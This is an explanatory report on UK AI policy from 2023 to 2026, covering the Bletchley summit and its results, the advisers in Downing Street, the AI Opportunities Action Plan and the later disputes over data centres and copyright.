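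Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford whether China had refused to sign the testing agreement. Clifford said no, China had not been asked to. He said ministers from all 28 countries had been free to join Donelan's track, in which China had taken part fully, but Sunak's track had always been for like-minded countries only. He called this a question of jurisdiction more than a disagreement. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, he said, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so each side would have to test its own.

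The first part of this answer fits what the Chinese ministry had announced five days earlier. But if the two tracks were planned from an early stage, officials could have explained them on the day and avoided the speculation. The argument about jurisdiction is also incomplete. American companies had customers in India and Nigeria, which both signed the declaration, but neither country was in Sunak's track. Clifford gave a better reason in the same answer when he mentioned shared values and long-standing security cooperation. The government would not discuss intrusive testing with states it did not trust with the results.

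Commentators have mostly judged the invitation to China a success. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, called it politically difficult but correct. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that leaving China out would not have slowed its AI development, and that global rules would mean little without China.

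Others doubted that it would lead to much cooperation. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security noted that Wu had used his speech to defend the open release of AI models and every nation's right to develop the technology. Drexel took this as a reference to American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips, which the United States had tightened two weeks before the summit. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, was more hopeful, telling the same reporters that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 without being on good terms.

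Clifford later thought the timing had been lucky. He told ChinaTalk that in 2023 China felt far behind in AI and the chip restrictions seemed to be working. A few months later, he said, Chinese companies were more confident, and he was not sure China would have agreed even to the thin layer if the summit had been in May 2024.

### What came out of Bletchley?

Clifford said the team would probably have settled in the summer for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. He told MPs the summit had produced four more substantial results, which he placed "at the upper end" of what the team had hoped for. Gill, who was outside government, gave almost the same assessment, though he called the aims narrow.

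#### The Bletchley Declaration

The declaration was the first shared international statement on what frontier AI is, what its risks are and how countries might deal with them together. Clifford counted 28 signatories. *After the Summit* (2023) explains that some reports give 29 because they include the EU. Clifford was right that the United States and China both signed, and Martin thought it was something of a coup for Britain to take the lead so soon after the Brexit crisis.

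Clifford told MPs that the declaration was a communiqué that created no formal obligations, and that the negotiators had to keep it fairly general so that everyone could sign. He would not describe the negotiations, but he named three questions they had left open. The first was whether companies should release powerful models as open source. Supporters value the transparency, while opponents worry because nobody can withdraw a model after its release. Countries also disagreed about how much the word "safety" should cover. The third question was what to do about the gap between the few countries whose companies make frontier models and the rest, which can only use them.

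At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the two sets of signatories corresponded to Clifford's two layers. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU signed a broader ministerial statement. The ten were the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, the same countries Clifford had listed for Sunak's track at Bletchley. China attended but did not sign the ministerial statement.

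#### The scientific report

Ministers agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, in time for the next summit. The organisers were thinking of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, though Clifford was wary of taking the comparison too far. Each of the 28 countries would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests. Yoshua Bengio would chair the panel, and a small secretariat would draft the report, which would contain no new research or recommendations.

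Bell worried that a text experts from 28 countries had to agree on would be out of date by the time it was published. Clifford replied that this was why the organisers had pushed for a second summit after six months instead of a year, and why they wanted Bengio, who was willing to work to that deadline.

Of the four results, this one has lasted best. Bengio's panel delivered an interim report for the Seoul summit and a full report in January 2025, before the Paris summit. He was still chair in December 2025, and his appointment, for 26 days a year, ran to the end of March 2026, according to Murray's answer to Parliament. The Carnegie Endowment saw the UN's plan for its own scientific panel on AI as building on the British one.

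#### The testing agreement

Nine companies agreed to work with governments, including their security agencies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Clifford called the agreement a landmark. He argued that companies should not do this testing alone, because they do not know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and because competition had made waiting more expensive. OpenAI had no serious rival when it spent six months testing GPT-4, he said, but each month spent testing its next model would delay sales.

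Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked how much the companies had really conceded. Clifford said that the agreement was not binding and that in theory the companies could withdraw the next day. The government had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the model, because it wanted to test each model in the form the public would use. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, also found Sunak's announcement light on detail.

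Most of the companies were slow to keep their side of the Bletchley agreement. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs, with Google DeepMind the main exception, had still not let AISI test their models before release. If competition might lead a company to shorten its own tests, as Clifford suggested, it might also lead the company to give the government less time for testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar criticism in May 2024, reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The institute pointed out that AISI could test a model only if the company agreed, and said evaluators had told the institute that current methods suited companies better than the public or regulators. The government never turned the agreement into law.

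The agreement led to further promises. At Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including one from China, promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit. The scheme was voluntary and did not bring the Chinese company into the testing by Western governments. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the ten governments and the EU also referred to the Bletchley statement on testing and agreed to coordinate their research.

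#### Two more summits

South Korea agreed to host a summit in about six months and France in about a year. Clifford admitted that counting this as an achievement might sound facetious, but he thought regular meetings would force governments and companies to report on their promises. Velasco and colleagues later credited the regular schedule with turning early discussions into firm commitments.

The Seoul summit took place on time, and the Paris summit took place in February 2025, about three months late. It was harder to keep them focused on safety. Clifford told MPs that Britain had pitched them to the hosts as AI safety summits and that the hosts had accepted on that basis, but that the hosts would decide the content. The Koreans added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The French called theirs the AI Action Summit and included separate tracks on subjects such as culture and the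 future of work.

### Was the summit too narrow?

Campaigners and academics complained before and after Bletchley that the government had focused on distant catastrophes, invited too few civil society groups and given too much attention to company bosses. In comments collected by the University of Oxford (2023) the day after the summit, one academic argued that the work of making AI fair and respectful of human rights had yet to be done, and that President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that week, had achieved more. The same academic called Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk on the last evening a mistake. Gill and Martin both thought the summit was a success, but they also disliked the interview.

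At the hearing Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, pressed Clifford on what he meant by safety and asked whether an AI system with an unacceptable bias was a safety risk. Clifford said it was. He wanted to know what powerful systems could do, who had access to them, and whether they did what their users intended. He counted discrimination, election interference and misinformation as safety risks, and rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risks because, he said, a year was already a long time in AI.

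He also denied that the organisers had left these subjects out. The government's researchers opened a first-day roundtable on AI's effects on society with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when hints suggested the user was working class. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, chaired another roundtable, where participants discussed misuse in biology and cyber-attacks, according to the UK government (2023).

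This rebuts the claim that the summit ignored present harms, but not the complaint that it gave them little weight. Later in the hearing, Clifford said that the summit had focused particularly on catastrophic risk and that countries still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues. None of the four results he listed dealt mainly with discrimination or jobs, and the testing agreement covered only the most extreme risks. Clark pointed out that the US government was already giving its agencies detailed instructions on using AI in areas such as policing, immigration and housing, while Britain had no plans to legislate.

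Martin worried more about misdirected effort than about fairness. He wrote that a decade or two earlier, governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid less attention to the faulty software behind everyday data theft. He feared that talk of human extinction could distort AI policy in the same way. Clifford did not answer this argument directly, but he thought the greatest burden should fall on the few companies building the most powerful models. He told MPs that small firms using those models need to know the developers have made them safe, and cannot afford to check for themselves. He gave the same answer to people who suspected that large companies were using safety rules to shut out rivals.

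Mian said that the press had exaggerated the split between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with future ones. He did not think the government's published list of the civil society organisations that attended favoured either side. The list does not show whether enough of them attended or whether they had any influence. The organisations had no part in the second day's sessions as Clifford described them, where ministers commissioned the report and the companies agreed to testing.

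### Who negotiated at Seoul and Paris?

Bell asked whether Britain should appoint somebody permanently, now that there would be a summit every six months or so. Clifford said that was for the department to decide. He expected Black to go back to his fellowship. Clifford himself was returning to his company, and said its shareholders were patient, "but not infinitely patient". Mian said that DSIT needed more international expertise but had not decided who would lead the work. He added that the task would be different because Britain would not be the host again.

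Britain co-hosted the next summit, which CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes as a partly online "mini summit" on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired the leaders' session. According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers planned to ask some participants how they were keeping their Bletchley promises. The UK government's list of participants includes China and several civil society groups, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute.

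Henry de Zoete, by then Sunak's AI adviser in No 10, was Britain's co-lead negotiator for the Seoul summit, according to his Oxford Martin School biography. It is unclear who the other co-lead was. As at Bletchley, two people shared the job, but this time Sunak used an existing adviser instead of bringing someone in for it. That made sense for a smaller event with an existing text to build on. It also tied the job to Sunak's time in office, which ended less than two months later.

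Starmer's government does not seem to have announced a representative of the kind Sunak had named for the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Clifford had become Starmer's AI adviser four weeks earlier, but DSIT's register lists no summit role for him that year. It is unclear who led the negotiations. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, attended in Starmer's place.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, which China signed. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. Sunak's closed session at Bletchley had focused on those questions, but the French made them one subject among many. A well-known envoy might have won stronger wording, but there is no evidence that the lack of one decided whether Britain signed.

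A month before the Paris summit, de Zoete and his co-authors had described the summits as an "improvised sequence" that depended on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly. They recommended a small permanent secretariat and a "troika" in which the past, present and next hosts would work together. Clifford had informally done something similar in November 2023, when he went to Paris in his last days as a negotiator to tell the next team what he had learned.

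## Who worked on AI inside No 10?

The people who advised the Prime Minister on AI from inside Downing Street were much less visible than Hogarth, who published reports on his work, or Clifford, who answered MPs' questions about his. Under Sunak the main adviser was Henry de Zoete, who held his post from 2023 to July 2024. The Cabinet Office (2025) gives his full title, "AI Adviser to the Prime Minister and Deputy Prime Minister", in a register of its board members' interests. The Deputy Prime Minister was Oliver Dowden, whose department was the Cabinet Office.

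### Sunak's AI adviser

De Zoete was a special adviser to Michael Gove at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, and then digital director of Vote Leave, which campaigned to take Britain out of the EU. In both jobs he worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser, as Trendall recounts. He also co-founded Look After My Bills, a service that automatically switched households between energy suppliers. A larger company bought it in 2019, and he has since invested in more than a hundred start-ups, according to his UK government biography.

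Although de Zoete had been a special adviser to Gove, Trendall reported that his AI post under Sunak was a civil service position. This removes most of the doubt that official lists leave about the post. De Zoete's March 2026 statement that he was pleased to be "rejoining the civil service" is consistent with that, but special advisers are technically civil servants too, so he could have been thinking of his time with Gove.

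As an ordinary civil servant, de Zoete could have managed staff and a budget, but there is no sign that he had much of either. His job did not have to end when Sunak lost the election, but he left that same month. The legal right to stay may not have mattered much to him, since an adviser to the Prime Minister is only useful if the Prime Minister wants the advice.

Throughout his time as AI adviser, de Zoete was also a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office's board. Dowden had reappointed him for a second term. Non-executives were meant to provide "independent advice, support and scrutiny", according to the government's news story *Cabinet Office Non Executive Directors Announced*. De Zoete was therefore advising Dowden on AI while helping to scrutinise Dowden's department. The Cabinet Office disclosed the overlap in its register.

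De Zoete's brief covered the work of both Hogarth and Clifford. His official biography credits him with leading "the UK's AI strategy", including the creation of AISI and the Bletchley summit. This is hard to take literally, because Hogarth, Ilott, Clifford and Black did so much of the work. Most likely he led on both projects within No 10, keeping Sunak informed and getting decisions from him, while the others recruited researchers and talked to foreign officials.

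He also stayed longer than the summit representatives and was still in No 10 in spring 2024, when Britain needed a negotiator for the Seoul summit.

### An ordinary week

There is no published diary of de Zoete's work, but policy advisers in No 10 do broadly the same things whatever their subject, and much of it is paperwork. A department that needs the Prime Minister's agreement sends a paper to the private office, the civil servants who manage what reaches the Prime Minister and record the decisions. The adviser on that subject adds a note on what the department wants, whether the Prime Minister should agree and what could go wrong. *Inside Government* (2024), a guide to Starmer's advisers by the lobbying firm Cavendish Consulting, lists such advice among the Policy Unit's main functions. The unit also reports on each department's progress and tries to keep departments on good terms with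 No 10.

A proposal that affects several departments needs the agreement of cabinet colleagues, which the minister in charge normally seeks by letter. Officials call this procedure a write-round. An adviser in No 10 often sees the draft and can ask for changes before the letter goes out, which is easier than objecting once other ministers have read it.

Before the Prime Minister meets the head of an AI company, the adviser prepares a brief on what the company wants, what the government wants in return and what the Prime Minister should avoid promising. Somebody then has to check whether the company has done what it agreed to do, such as provide the access to models that companies promised in 2023.

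Departments disagree about AI, often because they deal with different groups of people. If the technology department wants to let companies train models on books and music, for example, the culture department will hear from the writers and musicians who object. The adviser looks for a compromise with officials and special advisers on both sides. The adviser cannot order a department to accept a compromise, but can tell it what the Prime Minister is likely to support.

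If the two sides still disagree, the chief of staff may step in, or the Prime Minister has to choose. Sunak's chief of staff was Liam Booth-Smith. His work included aligning ministers and departments behind "a limited number of outcomes", according to *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*, a biography from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. The biography does not list AI among his duties in No 10. He is now head of external affairs at the AI company Anthropic.

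### One decision: making the Taskforce permanent

On 26 October 2023, Sunak announced that the Frontier AI Taskforce would become a lasting institute. The decision involved nearly every post that dealt with AI at the time.

Hogarth's September progress report gave Sunak and the Technology Secretary some evidence that good researchers would work for the government. According to his biography, de Zoete led the work from No 10 to set up the institute. Ilott, the team's director, had come from Sunak's private office, so he knew from experience how papers reached the Prime Minister and what questions came back.

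Clifford and Black were preparing a summit at which the government wanted companies to agree to let it test their models before release. That agreement would be more useful if the government had a permanent body to do the testing. Sunak announced the body himself six days before the summit opened, and the team stayed in DSIT.

The arguments behind the decision are not public, so it is unclear who first proposed a permanent institute, whether the Treasury resisted the cost, or whether anyone suggested giving AISI legal powers over companies. De Zoete's advice would have gone to Sunak in private notes, which governments do not normally publish. The evidence for his influence therefore comes mostly from official biographies, which their subjects usually help to write. UKTN's description of him as a key figure in founding AISI is some support, but it dates from 2026, when he was joining the institute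 as its director.

### Special advisers and the Policy Unit

It is harder to say who else in No 10 worked on AI. Each year the Cabinet Office publishes the name and pay band of every special adviser, under the minister who appointed them, but not the subjects they cover. Sunak had 45 special advisers of his own in March 2024, according to the Institute for Government. It is unclear whether any of them covered AI or he left the subject to de Zoete.

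More is known about Starmer's first team. In October 2024 Stuart Ingham ran a Policy Unit whose members covered the following subjects, according to Cavendish Consulting:

- economic policy
- home affairs
- foreign affairs
- energy, environment and climate
- education, early years and childcare
- infrastructure, housing and transport
- culture
- devolution
- health and public services

Nobody had AI or technology as a brief. Rav Athwal, the head of economic policy, or Varun Chandra, who dealt with business from outside the Policy Unit, could have covered parts of the subject, but Cavendish does not mention AI in describing either job. On paper, musicians and publishers therefore had somebody in the unit to argue their case on copyright, while technology companies did not. Peter Kyle and his advisers could still argue the technology companies' case from DSIT.

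Matt Clifford became Starmer's AI adviser in January 2025. His job included bringing together a team across No 10 and DSIT, according to the press release *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*.

By November 2025 Downing Street had a No10 AI Unit, where Michelle Rigozzi, a senior delivery adviser, led work on AI in healthcare. She had spent five years on health in the No10 Delivery Unit, which follows up the Prime Minister's priorities with departments, and five years before that in the NHS, according to *Dr Michelle Rigozzi*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Clifford and de Zoete had come to government from start-ups and investment, while Rigozzi knew how hospitals adopt, or fail to adopt, new ways of working, which Starmer needed if he wanted the NHS to use AI. It is unclear how many people worked in the unit, or whether it grew out of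 the team Clifford was asked to assemble.

DSIT had its own special advisers. Kyle had three in March 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Special adviser data releases* (2025). The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026) lists all three as working for him a year later at the Department for Business and Trade, where he had become Secretary of State. It lists five advisers for Liz Kendall, his successor at DSIT. One was temporary, and none had been on Kyle's team.

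Such turnover is normal for special advisers, but the department responsible for AI lost all its political advisers at once, along with whatever they had learned about the subject. Ilott, a permanent official, worked on AI under three prime ministers.

The number of Starmer's own advisers rose from 42 to 54 over the same year, and the total across government rose from 130 to 159. The lists do not include the advisers' policy briefs, so the increase is not evidence that more of them worked on AI.

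The public can learn little about special advisers' dealings with AI companies either. DSIT's *Special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings, April to June 2025* lists advisers' meetings only if they were with senior media figures. An office meeting with the head of an AI laboratory would therefore not appear unless the adviser accepted a gift or hospitality.

### The teams that build tools

Downing Street also employs data scientists, who use AI and other software to help the government do its existing work. Outsiders can easily confuse this with de Zoete's role, which was to advise Sunak on what the government should do about AI.

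The No 10 data science team, 10DS, lent the Frontier AI Taskforce computing resources in 2023. It also organises hackathons, events where teams build working prototypes in a day or two. In September 2025 it ran one at Imperial College London, after earlier events on clean technology and generative AI. Starmer's AI adviser and a junior Cabinet Office minister attended, according to Imperial Policy Forum's *Prime Minister’s AI Advisor and Parliamentary Secretary for the Cabinet Office* (2025). The adviser could therefore meet the technical staff and see what a small team can build with current models.

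Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's chief of staff, wanted more technical people in No 10. Early in 2025 he launched an "AI ideas" competition to find people inside and outside the civil service who could help Starmer "rewire" the state. Sylvester (2025) reported in *Robots at No 10* that a data science unit began work in Downing Street at the end of April. She compared the search to Cummings's earlier search for "misfits and weirdos", although McSweeney preferred to speak of disrupters and innovators. It is unclear whether the new unit was part of 10DS.

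The Incubator for AI (i.AI) builds products for the rest of government and is based in the Government Digital Service, outside No 10. Its job advertisement *Strategy Officer (HEO)* (2026) describes it as the government's applied AI team, which develops tools to improve how government works and how millions of people experience public services. It employs policy specialists as well as engineers and designers, but the policy specialists are there to help develop its products.

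In healthcare, for instance, i.AI might build a tool that drafts letters for doctors. Someone in Rigozzi's job would press the health department and the NHS to use it. If the rules barred the tool from using patient records it needed, an adviser like de Zoete would tell the Prime Minister whether to change the rules.

### Burnham's search for an AI adviser

When Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, he had to rebuild the Policy Unit. He chose Graeme Cooke, one of Starmer's policy advisers, as its director, PoliticsHome reported. In early September the team was still "taking shape", according to Rodgers (2026), in *Who's Who In Andy Burnham's No 10?*

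In October The Guardian reported that Burnham was looking for an AI adviser for the unit. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account. The adviser would prepare for AI's effect on the workforce, amid concern about junior jobs in professional services, especially for new graduates. The adviser would also cover frontier AI and the use of AI in public services.

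De Zoete's main projects were a testing institute and two safety summits, and his biography does not mention employment. The adviser's brief in 2026 still includes frontier AI, but it now also covers whether law and accountancy firms will keep hiring graduates.

That question involves more than AI policy, and the new adviser may at first have few colleagues to help with it. The Guardian reported that No 10 was also looking for an adviser on growth and the wider economy and had a gap on work and welfare.

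The public services part of the brief overlaps with the 2026 AI Taskforce's work. The Taskforce's staff report to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to the AI minister, Narayan, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. An adviser in the Policy Unit would probably be outside that reporting line and could give Burnham a second opinion on the Taskforce's proposals. It is unclear whether the new adviser would replace Jade Leung, who stopped being the Prime Minister's AI adviser in September, or work alongside her successor.

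## How was the AI Opportunities Action Plan written and carried out?

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and 18 days later Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative at Bletchley, was working for the new government. His task was to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose 50 recommendations became the basis of Starmer's AI policy.

### The commission

Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, announced the work on 26 July in a written statement to MPs, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024). He asked for recommendations by September and promised a new AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT to help carry them out.

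In the same statement, Kyle addressed risk separately, saying the government would legislate for the few companies that develop the most powerful models and give AISI a permanent basis in law. He said a consultation on this would follow "shortly".

The terms of reference, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), focus on growth. Clifford was to consider how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry, how AI could raise productivity, and how it could change people's dealings with the state. He was also to examine what adoption depends on, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulation. The terms did not include safety or AI's effect on jobs. Clifford reported to Kyle, and DSIT officials supported him.

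### Writing the plan, July 2024 to January 2025

The terms of reference promised interviews with experts from industry, universities, government, regulators and civil society. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) does not name them, but its footnotes show some of its sources. Two estimates of the time AI saves at work rest on "business leader interviews" in August 2024. The claim that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. Clifford cited the Tony Blair Institute for a target on public-sector pay and the Startup Coalition's manifesto on visas. He also used academic and official sources. No footnote cites a trade union, an environmental group or a body representing artists, though he may have spoken to some of them.

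Clifford's term as lead reviewer ended on 3 September 2024, according to DSIT's register, just over six weeks after it began, which fits Kyle's deadline. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025. Someone was still working on the text after his term ended, because several footnotes cite web pages accessed on 15 October, and one cites a page accessed on 3 December. Clifford may have carried on informally, or officials may have updated the references. The plan is in the first person throughout, so readers cannot tell which parts were written after September.

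Ministers probably needed most of the four months to agree on their response, which they published on the same day as the plan. Clifford also became Starmer's AI adviser that day.

The UK government (2025) classes the plan as an "independent report", a label it had also given to Hogarth's reports on his own team. The label fits Clifford's plan better, since he was not reviewing his own work. But DSIT officials helped him, some of the figures were the department's internal estimates, and Kyle wrote the foreword.

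### The argument and the 50 recommendations

Clifford defended spending on AI as an "asymmetric bet". If progress slows, he argued, Britain will still benefit from using today's models and from having better computers and more trained people. If progress continues, countries with a stake in advanced AI will help decide how it develops, and the rest will have to accept those decisions. He concluded that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much.

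The Action Plan is weak on the risk of building too many data centres. A data centre without customers takes up a grid connection that a factory or a housing estate could have used. Clifford did not put a total price on his recommendations, so readers could not weigh this risk against the risk of building too few.

The plan has three parts. Recommendations 1 to 30 cover the foundations: computing, data, skills and regulation. Recommendations 31 to 49 cover the use of AI, mostly in public services, where Clifford wanted departments to look for promising tools, test them quickly and spread the ones that work. The third part has only one recommendation, number 50, for a state unit to back British AI companies. Clifford, a venture capitalist, compared the approach he wanted to that of Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, and contrasted it with the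 "invisible hand" of the market.

### What did "agree" mean?

Starmer endorsed the plan and promised to take its recommendations forward. DSIT responded in detail in a separate document with the same main title, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, the law firm Wiggin counted 47 of the 50 recommendations as agreed. DSIT only "partially" agreed to recommendation 13, a collection of British media for training AI, and recommendation 21, easier visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. On recommendation 24, which concerned copyright, it replied that it had launched a consultation.

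In many cases DSIT agreed to less than Clifford had asked for.

| No. | What Clifford recommended | What DSIT agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A long-term infrastructure plan with a ten-year investment commitment | Publish a strategy and a ten-year "roadmap" |
| 28 | Require all regulators to report every year on how they have enabled AI innovation | Ask regulators with significant AI activities to report |
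| 38 | A faster process for buying AI, with small sums easily available for pilots | "Scope and understand options" |
| 42 | Make interoperable systems and reusable code compulsory | Use them whenever appropriate |
| 50 | A unit that could invest directly in AI companies | A "function" offering data, computing, help with recruitment and links to the security services |

DSIT said it would explore how to take forward each of recommendations 7 to 12, which were all about data. It was cautious partly because it could not promise much money until the government settled departments' budgets in the Spending Review later in 2025.

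### Five proposals and their fate

#### Public computing capacity

Researchers and start-ups can use the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers. In recommendation 2, Clifford asked the government to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030, starting within six months. Recommendation 3 was to let directors with "significant autonomy" allocate large amounts of computing time to a few important projects, because spreading it thinly would achieve little.

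He expected hardware to improve so fast that by 2030 each pound would buy eight times as much computing power. At that price, twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much, though a buyer would have to wait until 2030 to get the full saving.

In another footnote, Clifford assumed that the computing power AI needs would keep growing fourfold every year. At that rate, demand reaches twenty times its starting level in a little over two years, so a government that met the target in 2030 would still have fallen behind the growth he assumed. However, much useful research does not need the largest computers.

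The government accepted the target and later committed £2 billion to it, according to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the official report on the first year. It switched on Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025 and set aside up to £250 million for cloud computing. In January 2026 it announced a sixfold increase in supercomputer capacity at Cambridge, due by that spring. A further £750 million is for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will serve other sciences as well as AI. Not all of the progress is due to Clifford, since Hogarth's Taskforce was already helping to set up Isambard-AI in 2023.

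It is unclear whether the Cambridge expansion was finished on time, or how much of the twentyfold increase was in place by late 2026.

#### AI Growth Zones

Recommendation 4 was to create zones where developers could get planning permission and electricity more quickly. Clifford thought the zones could bring investment to former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, and suggested starting on government land such as Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. DSIT chose Culham as the first zone. It wanted a private partner to build a data centre there, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and possibly growing to 500.

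By January 2026 there were five AI Growth Zones: two in Wales, two in England and one in Scotland. DSIT credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, and gave each zone £5 million to encourage local use of AI. In August 2026 the government announced a £300 million investment in the Scottish zone, where Dell was to set up a base (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026).

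When Starmer's government announced the North East zone in September 2025, it said the zone could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) recounts that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later asked about the figure in a freedom of information request, and DSIT replied that it was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. No company had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region had also received planning permission six months before the zone existed. EuropeanPowell is a critic of the zones and advised on the group's report, but the explanation of the £20 billion came from DSIT. If DSIT included that estimate in its total of £28.2 billion, most of the total could be an estimate too.

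Data centre building has been slow across the country. In October 2026, the research group Science Works found that only 13 per cent of planned UK data centre capacity was under construction and that over two-fifths had no announced tenant (Koopman, 2026, *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*). Those figures cover all planned sites, both inside and outside the zones. Microsoft had already withdrawn from a project in Essex after delays in getting power.

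Clifford was therefore right that electricity was a bottleneck. But the lack of tenants suggests another problem that faster connections will not solve. A Science Works author told Koopman that demand for computing in Britain might also be low.

John Healey, Burnham's Chancellor, tried to speed up grid connections in his October 2026 Budget. His Data Centre Covenant offers important projects priority access to the grid if they meet conditions on local jobs, investment, energy and water.

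#### Public data

Clifford wanted the planned National Data Library to do more than publish what departments already held. In recommendations 7 to 12, he proposed that it quickly identify at least five valuable public data sets, collect new data in important fields, and offer data together with computing time to researchers who came to Britain. He compared the library's potential to that of UK Biobank, the health research database.

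The government gave the National Data Library over £100 million in the 2025 Spending Review. The government and Wellcome, a charitable foundation, committed up to £600 million to a Health Data Research Service, which will give researchers a single secure way to access health records. By January 2026, DSIT had issued guidelines on preparing data for AI and begun asking researchers and companies what data they wanted.

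The guidelines addressed a weakness in how the government published information. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes better use of data, found that AI chatbots often gave wrong answers about public services because the information was not in formats they could easily use.

The section on high-impact data sets in DSIT's one-year report describes only the health service and a store of school curriculum material. The health service was still appointing its leaders that winter. The funding is substantial, but a year after the plan the government was mostly preparing to release data.

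#### The Sovereign AI unit

DSIT left direct investment out of its first response to recommendation 50 and added the money later. The Sovereign AI Unit got up to £500 million, with James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital as its chair. In its first year, the unit gave computing time to researchers and start-ups, and £8 million to OpenBind, a project that produces data for drug discovery.

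It was to begin a new phase as an investor in April 2026. The UK Sovereign AI Fund advertises investments of £1 million to £20 million, although another part of its website gives a maximum of £10 million. It also offers companies fast-track visas and up to a million hours on specialised AI chips.

The fund is now run from the Cabinet Office and received another £140 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to the department's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). That announcement was about Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI. Two weeks earlier, the department's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced an investment in Fractile, which designs AI chips.

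Of the five proposals, this one has come closest to what Clifford asked for. The fund has money, a recognisable portfolio and the power to invest. It is less clear whether it can achieve his purpose, which was for the state to gain influence over how frontier AI is governed in return for its support. Fractile was raising more than £500 million, so a £20 million investment would be less than 4 per cent of the round, and a shareholder that small rarely has much say. Neither company makes the general-purpose models Clifford meant when he wrote about the frontier, though better chips could help those who do.

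#### Copyright and text mining

Text and data mining means copying large amounts of material so that software can analyse it, for example to train a language model on books. British copyright law allows this for non-commercial research. EU law also allows companies to do it, unless the owner of the work has objected.

In recommendation 24, Clifford proposed reforming the British rules to make them "at least as competitive as the EU". He argued that uncertainty was holding back both AI companies and the creative industries, and that the EU had found a way to support AI while leaving owners in control. The European approach is an opt-out, though he did not use that term.

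The government's consultation had begun only weeks before the plan came out, and its preferred option was an opt-out. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John fought it, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). Companies normally have to ask permission before they copy a work, but under an opt-out the author has to find out about the copying and object. A novelist who objected could not check that a developer had complied unless developers disclosed what they trained on. The strongest point on Clifford's side is that developers can train their models in other countries, so a strict British law might move training abroad without protecting the novelist.

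On 18 March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but it did not choose another. It promised a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and images, a taskforce on labelling AI-generated material, and a review of how creators can control their work online. *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in July publishers pressed ministers to make AI companies pay for licences, after Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August that disclosure could help creators assert their rights, but promised only to look at best practice.

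By October it was unclear which department now led on AI and copyright, and Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister for the creative industries to ask. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would start.

The courts may settle part of the question. In November 2026 Getty Images asked the Court of Appeal to find that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains that the case will leave other points open.

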